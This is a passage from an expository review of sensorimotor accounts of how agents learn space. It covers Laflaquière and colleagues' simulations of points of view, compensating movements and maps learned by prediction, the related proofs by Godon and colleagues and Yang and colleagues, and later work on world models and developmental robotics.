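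Their evidence comes from people who wear a single light-sensitive cell on a finger. When the cell receives enough light from within a cone of about 20 degrees, a device held in the other hand vibrates. The signal is only on or off, so it has no spatial content of its own. After a few minutes of moving the arm and wrist, blind and blindfolded people can point to a lamp and judge roughly how far away it is. If they keep still, they lose the impression of an object out there. If they keep the arm and hand in a straight line, they can find the lamp's direction but not its distance, because judging distance requires pointing at the lamp from different places.

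Lenay and Steiner warn that explaining space by movement risks circularity, because movement already takes place in space. Poincaré avoided this by starting from proprioceptive sensations, as Terekhov and O'Regan do. Lenay and Steiner reply that this makes perceived space a construction inside the perceiver, separate from real space. In their view, a perceiver's actions bring about a single space that contains both the body and the object, and science later refines it into objective space. If so, there is no hidden physical space for our perception to get wrong. But they acknowledge that their participants already had a notion of space before putting on the device, so their experiment cannot settle this.

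## Learning position and distance in robotics and AI

Robots usually get their notion of space from their designers. Engineers give an industrial robot the position and orientation of each of its parts. The programs they write for mobile robots to map buildings treat the map and the robot's movements as spatial from the start. Laflaquière and colleagues point out in *Discovering space* that even experiments in which a robot learns about its own body usually assume that it knows where some part of that body is. In *Learning agent's spatial configuration* (2015), Laflaquière and colleagues object that this built-in knowledge reflects how human designers perceive the world and may not suit a robot with quite different sensors.

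David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers's 1997 paper *Map learning with uninterpreted sensors and effectors* describes a program that learns a map without knowing at first what its sensors measure or what its motors do. Laflaquière and colleagues count it among earlier attempts to build perception from raw signals, but say that these attempts mainly looked for properties of the environment and did not define what makes an experience spatial. Laflaquière's group wanted to supply that definition and show how a naive agent could learn where its sensor is and how far it has moved.

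### Points of view

*Learning agent's spatial configuration* begins with an agent surrounded by five lights. Its one motor slides two light sensors along a line, and their two readings trace a curve as they move. If the lights are in different places, the same movement traces a completely different curve, so the readings alone give the agent no stable way to represent position.

The next agent has a second motor that moves the sensors along the same line. If the effects of the two motors add up, the commands (1, 3) and (2, 2) put the sensors in the same place and produce the same readings. When the lights are rearranged, the readings change, but they are still the same for both commands. The agent can therefore group its motor states in a way that does not depend on its surroundings.

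Laflaquière and colleagues call each such group a *point of view*. Two motor states M₁ and M₂ belong to the same point of view if

φ(M₁, E) = φ(M₂, E) for every E.

Someone who keeps a fingertip on one spot while swinging the elbow passes through many motor states, but the finger's point of view stays the same. In the paper's main simulation, a robot arm with spare joints carries a small retina at its tip. The retina's points of view form a plane combined with a circle. The plane corresponds to the retina's position. The circle corresponds to its orientation, because a full turn brings the retina back to its starting orientation.

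A point of view is not the same as a position in space. Suppose the agent can also make its sensor more sensitive. This changes the readings, so the agent has a new point of view, although the sensor has not moved. To separate the two cases, *Discovering space* returns to compensation. A shift of everything outside can have the same effect on the readings as a movement of the sensor, but normally no change outside matches a rise in sensitivity. A point of view P is therefore spatially related to the current one, P₀, if for every environmental state E there is another state E′ such that

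φ(P, E) = φ(P₀, E′).

### A map of where the sensor can go

Laflaquière and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated arm that moves in a plane. The arm has three segments of equal length, four joints, and a simple eye at its tip with a lens and six light receptors. Three numbers describe the eye's position and orientation, so the arm has one more joint than it needs. Each point of view is therefore a closed loop of joint states that all keep the eye in the same position and orientation.

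The arm faces an object made of ten lights. The object can shift without turning, or its lights can scatter into a new arrangement. After each change, the agent looks for a joint state that restores its earlier sensory state. If the object has shifted, the eye can follow it, as long as the arm reaches far enough. No movement can compensate for a new arrangement of lights.

The simulation found 648 compensating movements. They placed the eye at positions spread evenly over the area within the arm's reach, except for a hole around the arm's base, where the method for finding points of view did not work. The eye kept the same orientation throughout. Because the object never turned, turning the eye did not count as a displacement.

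To make a map, the program needs a distance between any two points of view. For each joint state in one loop, it finds the nearest joint state in the other loop and measures the gap. It then repeats this from the second loop to the first and uses the largest gap as the distance. Curvilinear component analysis, the method for flattening curved data that Laflaquière had used to count dimensions, then places the points of view on the map so that close ones stay close.

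Eye positions that are next to each other in the plane are also next to each other on the resulting map. But the map is rolled up like a tube, and its distances are wrong because the joints may have to turn a lot to move the eye a centimetre in one place and only a little in another.

The agent can correct the distances by using the object's displacements as a standard of length. It looks at the object from many points of view, the object shifts once, and the agent finds the movement that compensates for the shift from each point of view. These movements all compensate for the same displacement, so they should have the same length. The program sets each one to their average length and lays out the map again. After ten rounds, the two-dimensional map was flat and regular. In three trial reaching movements, the eye moved in a straight line when it followed the shortest path on the corrected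 map, whereas it had moved along a curve with the uncorrected map.

The corrected map doesn't give true distances in every direction. A map that doubled all east–west distances and left north–south ones alone would also give equal lengths to equal displacements. The agent would need to compare lengths in different directions, for example by watching a rod turn. The simulation leaves out rotations, which would disrupt the correction because when an object turns, the length of the compensating movement depends on how far the eye is from the centre of the turn.

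A more serious limitation is that the agent did not find the points of view or the compensating movements by exploring. To save computing time, Laflaquière and colleagues calculated both from the arm's known geometry, and they also used the object's actual displacement to find the compensating movements. A naive agent would have none of this information. Neither calculation uses the readings of the six light receptors. The simulation therefore shows what map an agent could build once it had found its compensating movements, but not that an agent could find them. Laflaquière and colleagues describe the method as illustrative and unrealistic as an account of development.

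### Maps that emerge from prediction

In *Unsupervised Emergence of Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz (2018) did without these calculations. They trained a neural network to predict what an agent would sense after a movement, then checked whether the network had also formed a map. They repeated the test with a more realistic arm and more runs in *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (2019).

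The network has two parts. The first turns a motor state into a short code, usually three numbers. The second predicts the next sensory state from the current sensory state and the codes for the current and next motor states. Training only reduces the error in this prediction. It does not reward the network for codes that look like positions, and the network never receives the sensor's true position.

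A map should make prediction easier, so there is reason to expect the network to form one. If two motor states have always produced the same sensory state, the network can give them the same code. What it then learns about one in a new environment also applies to the other.

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz compared three kinds of exploration, which differ in when the environment moves. Each training example consists of two motor states and the sensory states that go with them. In a simple world made of a grid of cells, the results were:

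| When the environment moves | Neighbourhoods on the map | Distances on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Within each example | Wrong | Wrong |
| Never | Right | Partly right |
| Only between examples | Right | Right |

The 2019 study used one measure for each column. The first is large when nearby sensor positions have codes that are far apart. For the second, the researchers stretched and skewed the codes to fit the true positions as closely as possible, then measured how much the distances between pairs of codes still differed from the true distances. They ran each simulation 50 times, compared with 10 in 2018.

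The results were similar for a three-segment arm that carried a 16-by-16-pixel colour camera around a room full of random objects, with two differences. When the room moved within each example, the codes still roughly followed the camera's position. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz attribute this to the walls, since an arm stretched to the right never receives the view from the far left of the room. Even inconsistent examples therefore contain some information about position. When the room never moved, the map was sometimes twisted, because two distant places could look alike and get the same code. Moving the room removed this ambiguity.

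The agent therefore needed a moving environment to learn regular distances, but not to learn neighbourhoods. In a fixed room, an agent can get the same effect by moving its own base. Laflaquière (2020), in *Emergence of Spatial Coordinates via Exploration*, simulated an arm on a base that hops around ten rooms. One of its four motor signals had no effect on the arm, and the network had to learn to ignore it. The distances were most accurate when the agent hopped between examples. This makes the method more practical for a robot, which can decide when to move its base.

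Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz leave open why training produces a map. In theory, the second part of the network could predict well from any code that preserved the necessary information, even one that looked nothing like a map. The sensor in these experiments also kept a fixed orientation, so the network never had to deal with rotations.

All these studies of position and distance used simulations. The only physical test in this line of research, the dummy-head experiment, concerned the number of dimensions. The 2018 study collected three million examples for each simulation. A physical arm that produced one example per second would need about five weeks to collect as many.

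### Predictions that combine as movements do

Godon and colleagues describe mathematically part of what these networks learn. Suppose an agent takes a step to the left and its camera image shifts ten pixels to the right. If this happens wherever the agent starts, the agent can predict the new image from the old one. These predictions combine in the same way as the movements. Two steps to the left shift the image by twenty pixels, and a step to the left followed by a step to the right leaves it unchanged.

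Godon and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an agent can conclude that two sequences of actions amount to the same movement if both lead to the same prediction, even if it doesn't know where it is. In a simulation, a toy agent learned to predict the results of its displacements and used these predictions to work out how displacements combine.

Unlike the earlier work, the proof does not require the agent to have a fixed base. But it still assumes that the agent can repeat an action, tell whether two actions are the same, and undo any action. A robot that jumps off a ledge may have no single action that takes it back up, although it might find a longer route. The account also leaves out the effort and timing of movements, which a physical robot has to control.

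### Use in current robotics and AI

Few studies seem to have built directly on this work. Most of them come from the Paris groups or from Laflaquière's later laboratory. Recent papers that draw on O'Regan's broader theory mostly apply it to other problems.

The clearest links are in developmental robotics. *Unsupervised Discovery of Behavioral Primitives from Sensorimotor Dynamic Functional Connectivity* (Díaz Ledezma, Marcel and Hoffmann, 2025) starts from sensorimotor contingency theory. Valentin Marcel had earlier worked with Argentieri and Gas on how a naive agent could represent its own body. The 2025 study simulates a body with two arms that flail for 30 seconds, somewhat like a newborn's. The program measured which of the body's signals carried information about each other from moment to moment, and used this to sort them into 23 groups that mostly separated touch, vision and proprioception.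 It also found 25 recurring patterns of connection between the groups, which a robot might later use to choose its movements. The method finds structure in unlabelled signals, but that structure concerns the body and its movements, not space.

O'Regan's own recent work in this field is also on a topic other than space. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025), which he co-wrote, models experiments in which a ribbon connects a baby's limb to a mobile overhead, and the baby can discover that moving the limb moves the mobile.

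Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, reviews attempts to describe the broader sensorimotor approach mathematically. In the simplest version, only the agent's actions can change its sensory state, and Pak describes adding a changing environment as an open area of research. The Paris work on space starts with a changing environment, because without one the agent would have nothing to compensate for.

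Yang and colleagues credit the "sensorimotor tradition" with the idea that spatial perception depends partly on lawful changes under movement. Their main theorem concerns how much of a hidden space an agent can recover. It applies when the agent's senses together distinguish every state and its internal code changes consistently with its actions. Under these and some technical conditions, the code is unique except for relabellings that give the same result whether applied before or after any action. They add that an action the agent never performs contributes nothing to the space it learns. Terekhov and O'Regan had reached a similar conclusion about agents with limited bodies.

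Other recent research resembles this work, but resemblance alone isn't evidence of influence. Much of it concerns *world models*, which are learned models that predict how an agent's surroundings will change:

- In *Neural Fields as World Models* (2026), a network learns to predict what it will see as an arm moves near a ball. The parts of the network that receive motor signals come to respond to the arm and not the ball, although nothing in training labels either one.
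- *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision* (2026) reports that a model trained through physical interaction encoded position three to five times as strongly as direction.
- *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) describes a network that learns to predict its own motion. Its units become active at places arranged in a triangular lattice, much like the grid cells in animals' brains.
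- In *Self-motion as a structural prior* (2025), information about an agent's own motion improves the maps that a predictive network learns, especially where the view alone does not reveal the location. The effect appeared in both simulated and real environments.
- *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) presents a system called Monty, which learns the shapes of objects by exploring them without any reward. It can then choose movements that help it tell a fork from a spoon.

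In the physics paper *Spacetime Emergence in the Memory of a Learning Agent*, LeMaitre and Perche (2026) simulated an agent that moves one of two quantum probes to different places and times. Its reward depends on how much information the probes share. From the agent's learned model, LeMaitre and Perche recovered the paths that light can take through spacetime, with a slope of 0.99994 (the exact value is 1). The agent learns which events can affect each other, but it does not have to discover coordinates, as a naive agent would, because its input is the probe's place on a grid of positions and times.

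### Would it help a robot?

Laflaquière and colleagues argue that a robot that used their method to learn space would need no human labels and would keep its knowledge when its surroundings changed. The joint states that hold an eye in one place are the same in a kitchen as in a garden. They also argue that the method works however the signals are encoded, so the same program could in principle run on robots with different bodies.

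The argument about surroundings is sound for a robot whose body does not change, but the experiments hardly test it. The 2018 prediction study did not evaluate how well its network generalised. The 2020 study trained its network on all ten rooms together and compared the codes with true positions, which does not show how well the network would predict in a room outside its training data.

The arm's map is also only partly independent of how the motors encode their commands. The same movements compensate for a given displacement under any encoding. But the map's initial distances come from differences between joint angles, and the correction averages these distances. A different motor code could therefore produce a map stretched differently in different directions, although equal displacements would still have equal lengths.

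The simple simulated worlds are a larger obstacle. The arm faces a single object. In a room with several objects, following one that moves would not restore the whole sensory state, as with the ball in front of the wall. An agent with two arms would have to move both tips together, as if a rigid bar joined them, and it would rarely do this by chance. Laflaquière and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn a separate local space for each arm or each part of its visual field and combine them later, but they did not simulate this. The agent must also explore faster than its surroundings change. Even a perfect map of where the eye can go doesn't show where other objects are, and a robot would need that information to pick them up or find its way around them.

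Other methods produce useful spatial behaviour without defining what space is. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) trained an agent to solve flat mazes using only occasional rewards. It found nearly the shortest paths through mazes it had never seen. This weakens the argument by Laflaquière and colleagues (2018) that systems trained on rewards transfer poorly to new tasks, though a new maze is a smaller change than a new kind of task. Li and Liu also found signs that the agent represented direction, distance and the layout of obstacles. They conclude that sustained interaction with the environment is enough to produce such representations. This agrees with O'Regan's view that spatial knowledge comes from acting, but it suggests that an engineer who only wants a robot to find its way may not need to build in a search for compensable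 changes.
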